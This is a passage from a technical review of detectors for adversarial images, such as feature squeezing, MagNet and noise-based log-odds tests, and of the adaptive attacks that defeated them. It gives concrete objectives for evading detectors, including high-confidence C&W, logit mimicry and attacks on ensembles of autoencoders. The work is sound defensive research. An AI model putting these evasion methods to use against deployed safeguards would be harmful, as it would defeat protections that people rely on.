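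In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested whether uncertainty could separate altered inputs from the originals in Prior Networks and three other models that output Dirichlet distributions. They used ordinary PGD aimed only at the label. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing scores about 50%. On CIFAR-10, the Prior Network scored 53.3% for the smallest changes and 35.4% for the largest. None of the four models was reliable, and larger changes were often harder to detect. On a small dataset of sensor readings, however, a model that estimates the density of the training data scored 99.0% for the largest changes.

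Standard adversarial training improved the labels but not the detection. This doesn't directly contradict the 25%, because standard adversarial training teaches a network to label adversarial examples correctly, not to be uncertain about them. It does suggest that any protection Prior Networks have comes from their special training, and that the Dirichlet output gives little by itself.

Kopetzki and colleagues also attacked the uncertainty directly, making unfamiliar images look familiar and ordinary images look suspicious. A system that refuses uncertain inputs is exposed to both attacks, so an attacker who can't get a false image accepted may still be able to get genuine ones refused.

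### Testing a batch instead of an image

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test images in batches rather than one at a time. They compare each incoming batch with a stock of clean images and ask whether both could have come from the same source. USAD stands for Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection, but the method uses neither dropout nor a posterior. It uses two statistics calculated from the values in the classifier's second-to-last layer.

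The variance discrepancy compares how widely these values spread across the images in each set. To compute the perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, USAD adds Gaussian noise to each image several times, records how the values vary together, and compares the patterns between the two sets. This second statistic is more similar to the dropout score, but its randomness comes from the input rather than the network. USAD combines the two statistics and sets its threshold by shuffling the images between the sets many times, which keeps the false alarm rate at a chosen level, here 5% of clean batches.

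With batches of only ten CIFAR-10 images, all altered by PGD with a limit of 4/255, USAD flagged every batch. Zhou and colleagues also tested it against an adaptive attack, a version of PGD that optimized for both a wrong label and a low test statistic. The table shows the share of adversarial batches that each test detected.

| Test | Static, 10 images | Adaptive, 10 images | Adaptive, 50 images |
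|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
| Covariance under noise | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
| USAD (both combined) | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

The variance discrepancy detected a static attack better than the covariance statistic did, but its performance dropped sharply when the attacker targeted it. The covariance statistic's performance dropped much less. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can easily adjust how widely the images spread, but finds it harder to make each image stable under noise while keeping the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner's results with dropout fit this explanation, since they needed extra distortion to make their adversarial examples stable across random changes.

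It's less clear why the combined test did so much better than either of its parts. Having to suppress both statistics at once may make evasion inherently harder. The combined statistic may also be harder to optimise, in which case a better loss function would lower the 81.8%. Testing this would require further attacks.

Even if the result holds up, the test does less than the dropout detector was meant to do. It can detect that something is wrong with a stream of images but can't identify which image is responsible, and a harmless change in the source of the images can also set it off. It also works only when adversarial images make up a good part of the stream, so an attacker who needs just one image to get through can send it among many clean ones. In static tests with batches of 50, USAD caught 90% of batches when 20 of the images were adversarial, but only 35% when 10 were.

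## Feature squeezing: comparing predictions before and after simplifying the image

Unlike a dropout detector, which varies the network, feature squeezing varies the image. It makes simplified copies of the image, runs the same network on each and flags the image if any prediction differs too much from the prediction for the original. This takes two or three extra passes through the network, compared with 30 to 50 for dropout, and works with any trained classifier.

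Xu and colleagues observed that digital images hold far more detail than a classifier needs. A grey pixel can take 256 values, yet people can read a handwritten digit just as easily when every pixel is either black or white. The extra detail gives an attacker more possible changes to choose from. Squeezing turns many slightly different images into the same simplified image, which removes many of those possible changes. A useful squeezer has to undo adversarial changes while barely changing the network's predictions on clean images, and these two aims conflict.

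### Three squeezers

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a smaller number of levels. For pixel values from 0 to 1, reduction to $i$ bits is

$$x_{\text{sq}} = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^i - 1)\,x\big)}{2^i - 1}$$

With $i = 4$ there are 16 levels, spaced 1/15 apart. A pixel of 0.40 stays at 0.40. If an attacker raises it to 0.43, it rounds back to 0.40, but if the attacker raises it to 0.44, it rounds to 0.47. Rounding therefore removes most small changes and enlarges the few that cross a boundary between levels.

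At 1 bit, every pixel becomes black or white, with the cutoff at 0.5. This suits MNIST, where most pixels are already close to black or white. A change of 0.3 can't affect the rounded value of any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. The network's accuracy on clean digits drops only from 99.43% to 99.33%. In a colour picture, 1 bit per channel leaves only eight colours out of 16.8 million, so Xu and colleagues used 4 or 5 bits for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

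Rounding does little against attacks such as JSMA, which change a few pixels by a large amount. Median smoothing deals with those by sliding a small window over the image, usually 2 by 2 pixels, and replacing each pixel with the median of the values in the window. Four values have two in the middle, and Xu and colleagues take the larger. If the window contains 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and a white speck of 1.0, the result is 0.2, which removes the speck.

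Non-local means searches a wider area around each small patch for similar patches and replaces the original with their weighted average. This averages out noise that differs from patch to patch but keeps the edges and textures the patches share. Xu and colleagues didn't use it on MNIST because images of digits contain few similar patches.

The table shows how often the CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label after squeezing, against attackers who did not know about the squeezers.

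| Squeezer | FGSM | BIM | C&W, L2 | C&W, L0 | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |
| 4-bit depth | 21% | 29% | 84% | 7% | 93.1% |
| Median, 2 by 2 | 38% | 56% | 87% | 88% | 89.3% |
| Non-local means | 27% | 46% | 84% | 11% | 91.2% |

All three squeezers undo most of the small, spread-out changes of the L2 attack. Only median smoothing undoes the L0 attack, and it lowers accuracy on clean images by more than five points. None of the three works well against FGSM.

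Xu and colleagues advise against relying only on the prediction for the squeezed image. An attacker could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, which looks like plain grey to a person, and the 1-bit filter would turn the image into any black-and-white picture the attacker wanted. A detector that also runs the network on the grey original would find that the two predictions differ.

### The score and the threshold

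Let $g(x)$ be the network's probability vector for image $x$. The score for one squeezer is the L1 distance between the two predictions, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. The joint detector uses several squeezers and takes the highest score:

$$s(x) = \max_k \; \| g(x) - g(x_{\text{sq},k}) \|_1$$

The score runs from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when the network assigns all probability to one class before squeezing and to another afterwards. Half the score is the share of probability that moved between classes. Xu and colleagues chose the maximum across squeezers because they expected different squeezers to work on different attacks, and a defender doesn't know which attack to expect.

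The threshold is chosen using only clean images, so that no more than 5% of their scores exceed it. For CIFAR-10, it was 1.1402. Suppose, for simplicity, there are two classes. If the network gives probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for the original and (0.2, 0.8) for a squeezed copy, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 and the detector flags the image. If it gives (0.7, 0.3) and then (0.3, 0.7), the score is 0.8 and the image passes, even though the most likely class has changed.

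The threshold has to tolerate a change of label because median smoothing often changes the network's predicted label on clean CIFAR-10 pictures too. Used alone, median smoothing needs a threshold of 1.1296 to keep false alarms near 5%, while the 5-bit filter needs only 0.3301 and non-local means only 0.2910. When all three share one threshold, median smoothing determines it, and scores from the other two squeezers rarely reach it. Adding them to median smoothing raised the share of adversarial examples caught on CIFAR-10 only from 83.6% to 84.5%. Xu and colleagues expected separate thresholds to work better and left them for future work.

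On MNIST, squeezing barely changes the model's predictions on clean digits, so the threshold could be as low as 0.0029. At that threshold, the detector flags an image when squeezing shifts about 0.15% of the probability between classes.

### Results against static attacks

The tests used up to eleven attacks on each dataset, with 100 images per attack. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, DeepFool (which looks for the nearest boundary between classes), and two targeted versions each of JSMA and the three C&W attacks. Half of the images were used to choose the threshold and half to test it.

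| Dataset | Squeezers | Detection rate | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit, median | 98.15% | 3.98% | 99.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit, median, non-local means | 84.53% | 4.93% | 95.74% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit, median, non-local means | 85.94% | 8.33% | 94.24% |

The ImageNet detector missed its 5% target for false alarms, which flatters its detection rate a little.

Detection rates on the colour datasets varied widely by attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every L2 C&W example but only 20.8% of FGSM examples and 55% of BIM examples. On ImageNet, it caught 43.4% of FGSM examples and 64.4% of BIM examples. The detection rate averaged about 94% across the nine CIFAR-10 attacks other than FGSM and BIM, so the overall average depends on how many attacks of each kind the testers included.

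Xu and colleagues called this surprising, since FGSM and BIM are older and cruder than C&W. They suspected that the squeezers are suited to small changes and that these two attacks make larger ones. C&W keeps its changes as small as it can, so a little smoothing often restores the correct prediction. FGSM doesn't minimise its changes, and its examples are more robust to smoothing. It fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 85% of images, and the detector missed nearly four fifths of those. This one-step attack makes no attempt to evade the detector, yet it succeeded on roughly two images out of three.

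### He and colleagues' adaptive attack

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues asked whether several weak defences combine into a strong one. Their first case was feature squeezing, and they attacked an early version of the detector. Xu and colleagues had reported in a short note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), that a similar early version was 98.80% accurate on MNIST and 87.50% accurate on CIFAR-10 against static C&W attacks.

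They first attacked each squeezer separately. A median filter passes gradients through to the pixels, so they treated it as part of the network and ran the C&W attack on the two together. Rounding is harder to attack because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. For that squeezer, they ran the ordinary attack and checked after every step whether a rounded copy of the image also fooled the network. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original.

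The attack on the combined detector ran two copies of the network at once, one on the image and one on its median-smoothed copy, and followed the gradients of both. It did not use the rounded copy to compute gradients, but it accepted a result only if all the predictions, including the one for the rounded copy, lay within the detector's threshold of 0.3076.

The attack succeeded on every image in both datasets. The table gives the average L2 distortion.

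| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median, 2 by 2 | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Bit depth (1 bit for MNIST, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, as a detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Median smoothing gave almost no protection, and larger windows could make the network easier to attack. With a 5 by 5 window on MNIST, an attack needed a distortion of only 0.61, less than half of what it needed against the undefended network. Reducing the bit depth increased the distortion an attack needed, and adding the median filter on MNIST increased it by another 23%.

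In the CIFAR-10 column, the smallest change found that beats the 3-bit filter alone is 0.945, while the smallest that beats the combined detector is 0.601. The first figure should be no larger than the second, because an image that beats the combined detector must get nearly the same wrong prediction in all its versions, so it will normally also beat the 3-bit filter. Random restarts probably missed smaller changes that beat the single filter, so its protection is weaker than the table suggests.

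The adversarial CIFAR-10 images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the clean images they came from, so the network was more consistent on the adversarial images than on the real ones. Their distortion is equivalent to changing each colour value by about 3 levels out of 255, which nobody would notice. The MNIST result is less impressive because the distortion was 4.76, or about 43 levels per pixel. He and colleagues called this very small, but Carlini and Wagner thought people could begin to notice changes to digits at a distortion of 3.81.

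### The reply from Xu and colleagues

Xu and colleagues obtained the attack code and ran it on their final MNIST detector, which had a different network and a threshold about a hundred times stricter. The attack now succeeded 68% of the time when untargeted, 44% when the target was the next digit up, and 24% when the target was the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. It took around 20 seconds per image, about 60 times as long as the ordinary C&W attack.

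They also objected that the attack could change any pixel by any amount. With no limit, an attacker can always get the label they want by drawing a different digit. Many of the successful images looked suspicious, with the most altered pixel changed by 0.79 to 0.89 on average. Xu and colleagues therefore capped the change to each pixel at 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, and the success rate fell to 1% for the untargeted attack and 0% for the other two.

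This last result is weaker than it looks, because Xu and colleagues clipped the changes after the attack had made them instead of running an attack designed to stay within 0.3. An L2 attack has no reason to avoid large changes to single pixels, so cutting off most of those changes naturally spoils the attack. A fair test would optimise the attack under the 0.3 limit from the start.

The claim may still be right for MNIST, because the 1-bit filter limits what an attacker can change. If each pixel can change by at most 0.3, the attacker can alter the black-and-white copy only where the original pixel lies between 0.2 and 0.8, which mostly means the blurred edges of the pen strokes. The attack must then make the network misread a copy that is nearly the same as the clean one. Colour images lack this protection because a 5-bit filter has steps of 1/31, or about 0.032, so even a change of 0.008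 moves about a quarter of evenly spread pixel values to a different level.

Xu and colleagues then tried making the squeezer unpredictable. They drew the cutoff of the 1-bit filter from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625, so that the attacker couldn't know which pixels would turn black. They also built an attack against this defense that took cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 into account at once. The success rates below are for attacks with no cap on distortion.

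| Attacker's goal | Fixed cutoff | Random cutoff | Random cutoff, attack on three cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 68% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| Next class | 44% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| Least likely class | 24% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

The new attack regained most of the lost success rate, and when targeting the least likely class it succeeded more often than the old attack had against a fixed cutoff. It needed more distortion, which rose from 2.80 to 3.63 for the untargeted version. Carlini and Wagner had beaten dropout in the same way. The attack used only three cutoffs, so 46.5% is unlikely to be the limit.

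The exchange seems to have stopped there. The doctoral dissertation *Adaptive and Diverse Techniques for Generating Adversarial Examples* (He, 2018) repeats the original figures for feature squeezing without discussing the new test.

### Raising the attacker's confidence

An attack designed without regard to the detector turned out to be more effective. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, used the networks, squeezers and thresholds from the final paper and changed only the strength of standard attacks. For C&W, they raised the confidence margin $\kappa$, which Xu and colleagues had set to 10 in their tests. The next table shows how often C&W evaded the CIFAR-10 joint detector, and the average L2 distortion.

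| $\kappa$ | Any wrong label | Distortion | Least likely class | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0% | 0.45 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 6% | 1.01 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 94% | 2.13 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 100% | 4.96 |

The detector stopped every targeted example at $\kappa = 10$, as in the original paper, but almost none at $\kappa = 50$. At a high margin, the target class leads by so much that smoothing can reduce its lead without changing the predicted class. Both predictions are then close to 100% for the same wrong class, so the L1 distance between them is close to zero.

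Sharma and Chen also used EAD, the elastic-net attack, which adds the L1 size of the change to the C&W objective:

$$\text{minimise } \; c \cdot f(x') + \beta \|x' - x\|_1 + \|x' - x\|_2^2$$

Here $f$ is the C&W loss and $\beta$ sets the weight of the L1 term. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, and penalising it favours larger changes to fewer pixels. At low confidence, EAD usually evaded the detectors more often than C&W did.

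The MNIST results are directly relevant to the earlier dispute because they use the same network and threshold as the re-test by Xu and colleagues. Each cell gives the success rate, with the average L2 distortion in brackets.

| Attacker's goal | He and colleagues' adaptive attack, as re-tested | EAD, $\kappa = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 68% (2.80) | 80% (2.77) |
| Next class | 44% (4.14) | 65% (3.75) |
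| Least likely class | 24% (4.67) | 78% (4.12) |

The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different samples of 100 digits and the EAD averages seem to include images that the detector caught. Even so, EAD, which took no account of the detector, succeeded more often in every row than the attack designed to evade it, with no more distortion. At $\kappa = 40$, EAD succeeded on 97% to 100% of the digits. The adaptive attack's success rates of 68%, 44% and 24% therefore reflected the limits of that attack and made the detector look much stronger than it was. The adaptive attack probably did worse partly because it had to lower a distance between softmax probabilities without any gradient from the rounded copy. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout had failed because of a similar problem of scale.

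He et al. were right in their main claim that feature squeezing doesn't stop an attacker who prepares for it. Their own attack and the high-confidence attacks show this clearly on CIFAR-10. Their 100% success rate on MNIST, however, was against an early detector with a loose threshold and involved changes large enough to see.

Xu and colleagues were right that the limit on distortion matters, at least on MNIST. Sharma and Chen's results don't contradict the figures Xu and colleagues reported for a limit of 0.3. The EAD examples changed some pixels by more than 0.9, and BIM reached its best results on MNIST only with changes of about that size, which left the digits visibly distorted. But the argument doesn't hold for colour images. On CIFAR-10, FGSM evaded the detector about four times in five while changing each colour value by only 0.016, half the usual limit of 8/255. BIM evaded it on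 every image with an average maximum change of 0.07, or about 18 levels out of 255.

Neither He and colleagues nor Sharma and Chen attacked the ImageNet detector, so it has had less scrutiny. Its results against static attacks give little reason for confidence, because it missed more than a third of BIM examples, in which no colour value changed by more than about one level out of 255.

### Mean blur

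Squeezing with an average instead of a median is even easier to defeat. Li and Li had proposed blurring each image with a 3 by 3 averaging filter before classifying it, and Carlini and Wagner tested this as one of ten defences. Against a static C&W attack with low confidence, the blur removed 80% of the adversarial examples. An attack not designed for the blur had to raise its confidence to get past it, which tripled the distortion.

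An attacker who knows about the blur can defeat it much more easily. Averaging over a 3 by 3 window is the same as applying a convolutional layer with nine equal weights, so the blur and the classifier together form a network with one more layer. Carlini and Wagner ran their attack on this combined network, and it needed no more distortion on average than it did without the blur.

Their attack only has to fool the network on the blurred image, whereas a detector that compares predictions would also require the attacker to fool the network on the original. The median-filter results of He and colleagues suggest that this extra requirement adds little difficulty, since one small change can usually fool the network on both versions.

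### MagNet: a filter learned from clean images

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) replaces the fixed filter with a trained autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a simpler internal representation. An autoencoder trained only on clean images should copy clean images well and adversarial ones badly, so MagNet rejects an image that differs too much from its copy. It can also reject an image if the classifier's predictions for the image and the copy differ too much, which is the same test as in feature squeezing. If the image passes, the classifier labels the copy instead of the original, in the hope that copying has removed any small adversarial change.

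MagNet measures the gap between predictions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each probability vector with the average of the two. Meng and Chen first divide the logits by a "temperature" such as 10, because softmax makes very confident predictions of the same class nearly identical. Suppose the logits are (20, 0) for the image and (10, 0) for the copy. Softmax gives the first class more than 99.99% in both cases, but with a temperature of 10, the probabilities become 88% and 73%. This addresses a weakness that Sharma and Chen later exploited in feature squeezing, where two confident predictions of the same class score close to zero even if their logits are far apart.

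Xu and colleagues compared feature squeezing with MagNet at matched false positive rates. On MNIST, MagNet detected 95.6% of successful adversarial examples and feature squeezing detected 78.8%. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing did better, detecting 61.9% to MagNet's 50.5%. The false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 1.28%, about a quarter of feature squeezing's usual rate, and lowering it that far reduced feature squeezing's detection rate by more than 20 percentage points.

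Meng and Chen conceded that MagNet fails against an attacker who has the autoencoder's weights, in which case the C&W attack fooled it every time. They argued for defending against a weaker attacker, who knows the design and the training data but not the weights, and borrowed an idea from cryptography, where security depends on a secret key. The defender trains several autoencoders with a penalty for being similar, then picks one at random for each session or each image. Accuracy against the C&W attack rose from 0% to 80%.

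Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, defeated this version within months by training 32 autoencoders of their own. Their attack looked for one image that would beat all of them:

$$\text{minimise } \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \sum_j \ell_j(x') + d \sum_j \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j, \, 0\big)$$

The term $\ell_j$ is the C&W loss on the $j$th autoencoder's output, so it falls when the classifier gives that output the target label. $D_j$ is the $j$th detector's score and $\tau_j$ is its threshold. The last term is zero once every detector accepts the image. To leave a safety margin, Carlini and Wagner set their thresholds to reject 1% of clean images, while the real defender rejected only 0.1%.

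They then tested the images against a defender with 16 autoencoders that the attack had never used. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Average distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Keeping the weights secret gave little protection because autoencoders trained on the same task respond to an adversarial image in much the same way, so a change that defeats 32 of them will usually work against another.

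### Rotations, flips and other transformations

Other detectors make the same comparison with different transformations. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, review detectors that rotate, shift or shear the image, compress it as a JPEG, or remove its fine detail with a frequency filter. They also tested nine kinds of transformation on an ImageNet classifier, using 600 adversarial examples from each of three static attacks. For each transformation, they chose the threshold that best separated clean from adversarial training images. Some of their results follow.

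| Transformation | C&W caught | FGSM caught | BIM caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit depth | 100% | 41% | 9% | 33% |
| Median smoothing | 99% | 77% | 53% | 12% |
| Maximum smoothing | 96% | 71% | 88% | 21% |
| Horizontal flip | 99% | 80% | 41% | 12% |
| Rotation by 10° | 96% | 78% | 52% | 13% |
| Enlargement by 10% | 100% | 73% | 13% | 13% |

Nearly every transformation caught the C&W examples, but most missed a large share of the BIM ones. Maximum smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the brightest in its window, missed fewer, though it also flagged a fifth of clean images. Xu and colleagues had found the same pattern with other squeezers and another network. Flipping an image removes no detail, yet it works about as well as smoothing. This suggests that detection depends less on the particular noise an attack adds than on how narrowly the attack succeeded,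 since almost any disturbance will change the prediction when the attack has barely succeeded.

This is a reason for caution about the high detection rates reported for several of these designs against C&W. According to its designers, one rotation-based detector in the review reached nearly 99% accuracy against C&W even when the attacker knew about the detector. The feature squeezing experiments suggest that this result may depend on how high they set $\kappa$ and whether the attack optimised over the rotations themselves.

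Because the results were uneven, Liu and colleagues combined all nine transformations. Their detector, AdvJudge, feeds the nine scores into a small neural network that decides whether the image is adversarial. In a test where half the images were adversarial, it flagged 94% of the adversarial images, and 92% of the images it flagged were adversarial, which implies a false positive rate of roughly 8%. This is a clear improvement on any single transformation, but AdvJudge was trained on C&W, FGSM and BIM examples and tested on the same three attacks, none of which was designed to evade it.

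## Adding random noise to the input

A detector that adds random noise changes the image, as feature squeezing does. The change differs on every run, as with dropout, so the attacker can't know exactly which altered copies the network will see. Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 that noise undoes many adversarial examples made by iterative attacks, and in 2019 two research groups published detectors that rely on this. Both groups tested their designs against attackers who knew about the detector, which few earlier designers had done, and both reported that a useful share of attacks still failed. Stronger attacks defeated both detectors within a year.

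### The log-odds test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measured how noise changes the gap between two logits. Suppose the network gives image $x$ the label $y$, and let $z$ be any other class. The log-odds between them are

$$o_{y,z}(x) = Z(x)_z - Z(x)_y$$

where $Z(x)_z$ is the logit for class $z$. This is the logarithm of the ratio between the two softmax probabilities. It is negative because $y$ has the highest logit, and the further it lies below zero, the larger the lead of $y$ over $z$. Adding noise $\eta$ shifts the log-odds by

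$$g_{y,z}(x, \eta) = o_{y,z}(x + \eta) - o_{y,z}(x)$$

The shift is the amount of its lead that $y$ loses to noise. Some losses are normal, and they depend on the classes, since noise blurs the difference between a cat and a dog more than the difference between a cat and a truck. Roth and colleagues therefore computed the mean $\mu_{y,z}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{y,z}$ of the shift for every pair of classes on clean training images. The test statistic is the average standardised shift over many draws of noise:

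$$\bar g_{y,z}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[ \frac{g_{y,z}(x,\eta) - \mu_{y,z}}{\sigma_{y,z}} \right]$$

The detector flags the image if $\bar g_{y,z}(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau_{y,z}$ for any class $z$ other than $y$. With ten classes there are 90 thresholds. Roth and colleagues chose the values that caught the most attacks on a held-out set while keeping false positives below 1%, or below 5% in some tests. The calibration therefore used adversarial examples as well as clean images.

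In an invented example, the network labels a clean photograph "frog", and the logit for "frog" leads the logit for "truck" by 8. With noise the lead averages 7, a shift of 1. An attacked copy gets the label "truck" with a lead of 20 over "frog", and noise cuts that lead to an average of 9. The label is still "truck", but the shift is 11. If clean images have an average shift of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 for both pairs, the standardised scores are 0 for the clean photograph and 10 for the attacked copy.

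Feature squeezing would miss a drop like this one because it compares softmax probabilities, and softmax gives "truck" almost the same probability whether its logit leads by 20 or by 9. The log-odds test measures the drop because it works on the logits.

### Why noise favours the true class

Adding noise to an attacked image gives the same result as adding the attacker's change to a noisy copy of the clean image. The attacker tuned that change to the exact original, so it works less well on the noisy copy, which to the network still closely resembles its true class. Noise therefore reduces the wrong class's lead over the true class in particular. It also somewhat reduces the predicted class's lead on a clean image, but it doesn't push the image towards any one other class.

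Roth and colleagues supported this account with several measurements on CIFAR-10. The distance from an attacked image to its original was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset. They also moved away from attacked images in random directions, averaged the network's predictions, and found that the region with the wrong label was a narrow cone surrounded by the true class.

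The drift is usually too weak to restore the correct label. On the seven-layer network used for most experiments, noise raised the probability of the true class faster than that of any other class, but the true class did not become the most probable at any noise level. A detector that only checked for a changed label would miss many of these images.

The test also does not depend on attacked images being unusually close to a boundary. PGD examples were on average slightly further from the nearest boundary than clean images were (an L2 distance of 0.37 versus 0.27). Dropout and feature squeezing work best on images that have barely crossed a boundary, and both did badly against iterative attacks that pushed images further past it.

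### Results, and a first adaptive test

The detector added noise of several types and sizes to the input, made 256 noisy copies for each, and took a majority vote. Using one well-chosen type of noise and fewer copies worked nearly as well in about a tenth of the time. The PGD attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Network | Attack | Detection rate | False positive rate |
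|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | PGD | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | PGD | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | C&W, L2 | 91.6% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, five networks | PGD | 99.6% to 99.9% | 0.3% to 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | PGD averaged over noise | 71.4% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | PGD averaged over noise | 75.5% | 2.8% |

The test also points to the true class, whose log-odds rise most. A small classifier trained on the standardised shifts used this to correct the labels. On the wide network, accuracy under static PGD rose from 2.6% to 92.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 96.2% to 96.0%.

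The last two rows of the table come from an adaptive attack. Roth and colleagues followed the method that Carlini and Wagner had used on dropout and averaged the attack's loss over 100 noisy copies at every step. They also tried following gradients through the statistical test, which worked less well. They concluded that an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it, although their own attack got more than a quarter of its examples past the wide network's detector.

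### Imitating the logits of a clean image

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, found that averaging over noise was the wrong way to evade the detector. The detector tests whether noise shrinks the predicted label's lead over the others by a normal amount, and averaging only keeps the wrong label in place under noise.

Their logit mimicry attack starts from clean images. For each class $t$ the attacker records two profiles, the average logits of clean images with that label, $h_t$, and the average logits of the same images with noise, $h'_t$. The attack then searches for a change that brings the image's own logits close to both:

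$$\text{minimise } \; \alpha \, \|Z(x') - h_t\|_2 + (1-\alpha) \, \|Z(x'+\eta) - h'_t\|_2$$

Hosseini and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.25, so the noisy copies account for three quarters of the loss. If the search succeeds, the classifier gives the image the target label with an ordinary lead, and noise reduces that lead by an ordinary amount.

They attacked a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with 50 steps of PGD and the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. They also built a stronger detector, a small neural network that takes the clean logits and the average noisy logits as input and can detect irregularities that the statistical test misses. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for one of the four noise levels they tried.

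| Attack | Statistical test | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| C&W loss, $\kappa = 50$ | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| C&W loss, averaged over noise | 3.6% | 74.9% |
| Logit mimicry | 0.3% | 0.0% |

At $\kappa = 50$, the C&W attack had evaded feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 more than 90% of the time. The two experiments use different networks and distortion limits, but the 96.6% here is consistent with the expectation that a test on logits withstands attacks that simply raise confidence.

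The result in the middle row depends heavily on the false positive rate and the noise level. When Hosseini and colleagues allowed 5% false positives instead of 1%, the statistical test caught 48.8% of the same examples, up from 3.6%. With much stronger noise, it caught 77.6% even at 1% false positives. Roth and colleagues could therefore get a reassuring result from this attack without making an obvious mistake. Neither detector flagged more than 2.2% of the mimicry examples at any noise level, even with 5% false positives.

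A defender could respond by training the detector on mimicry examples. This detector caught 62.7% of them at a 5% false positive rate, but detection fell to 1.7% when the attacker added the new detector's output to the loss. Hosseini and colleagues then alternated attack and retraining for 25 rounds. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original mimicry examples but only 2.9% of new ones made against it.

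### Why the earlier attacks had failed

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, arrived independently at a very similar attack while breaking thirteen published defences. They split the shift into two parts, which makes it clear what each earlier attack got wrong:

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[g_{y,z}(x,\eta)\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[Z(x+\eta)_z - Z(x+\eta)_y\right]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{Z(x)_y - Z(x)_z}_{s_2}$$

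Here $s_2$ is the lead without noise, and $s_1$ is the negative of the average lead with noise. An image passes only if their sum is small. The frog example, again with invented figures, shows how different attacks fare against a threshold of 2.5.

| Image | Label | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Shift | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | frog | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | no |
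| C&W, just past the boundary | truck | 1 | −3 | 4 | 3 | yes |
| PGD | truck | 20 | 9 | 11 | 10 | yes |
| PGD averaged over noise | truck | 25 | 19 | 6 | 5 | yes |
| Logit matching | truck | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | no |

The C&W example has a modest lead, which noise eliminates. PGD keeps raising the loss while it runs, so it produces a larger lead than any clean image has, and noise can reduce a large lead by more. Averaging over noise helps preserve the lead but doesn't limit its size. In the fourth row, the network would very confidently classify the noisy copies as "truck", but the detector would still flag the image.

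Tramèr and colleagues chose a loss that fixes the size of the lead. They picked a clean image $x_t$ from the target class and used PGD to minimise

$$\|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, this attack fooled the classifier every time. The detector flagged 17% of the images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the thresholds needed to keep the false positive rate fixed with ten sources. The attack's loss does not yet account for noise, but it already works better than the attack that averaged over noise.

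They then averaged the same loss over noisy copies of the input, which also controls $s_1$. Detection fell to 0%, compared with the 71.4% that Roth and colleagues had reported. The detector wrongly flags a few clean images, so it now flagged adversarial images less often than clean ones.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples at all. Their experiments support this for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, and the result of Tramèr and colleagues supports it for another, but neither group attacked a network with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues note that it is hard to make one image's logits match those of another class in such networks, and they leave open whether the noise test would then work. In an encouraging related result, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026)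 reports that both adversarial training and training on noisy images improved a detector based on a classifier's margin. As with Prior Networks, though, an evaluation would have to separate the detector's contribution from the classifier's.

### Requiring a boundary nearby

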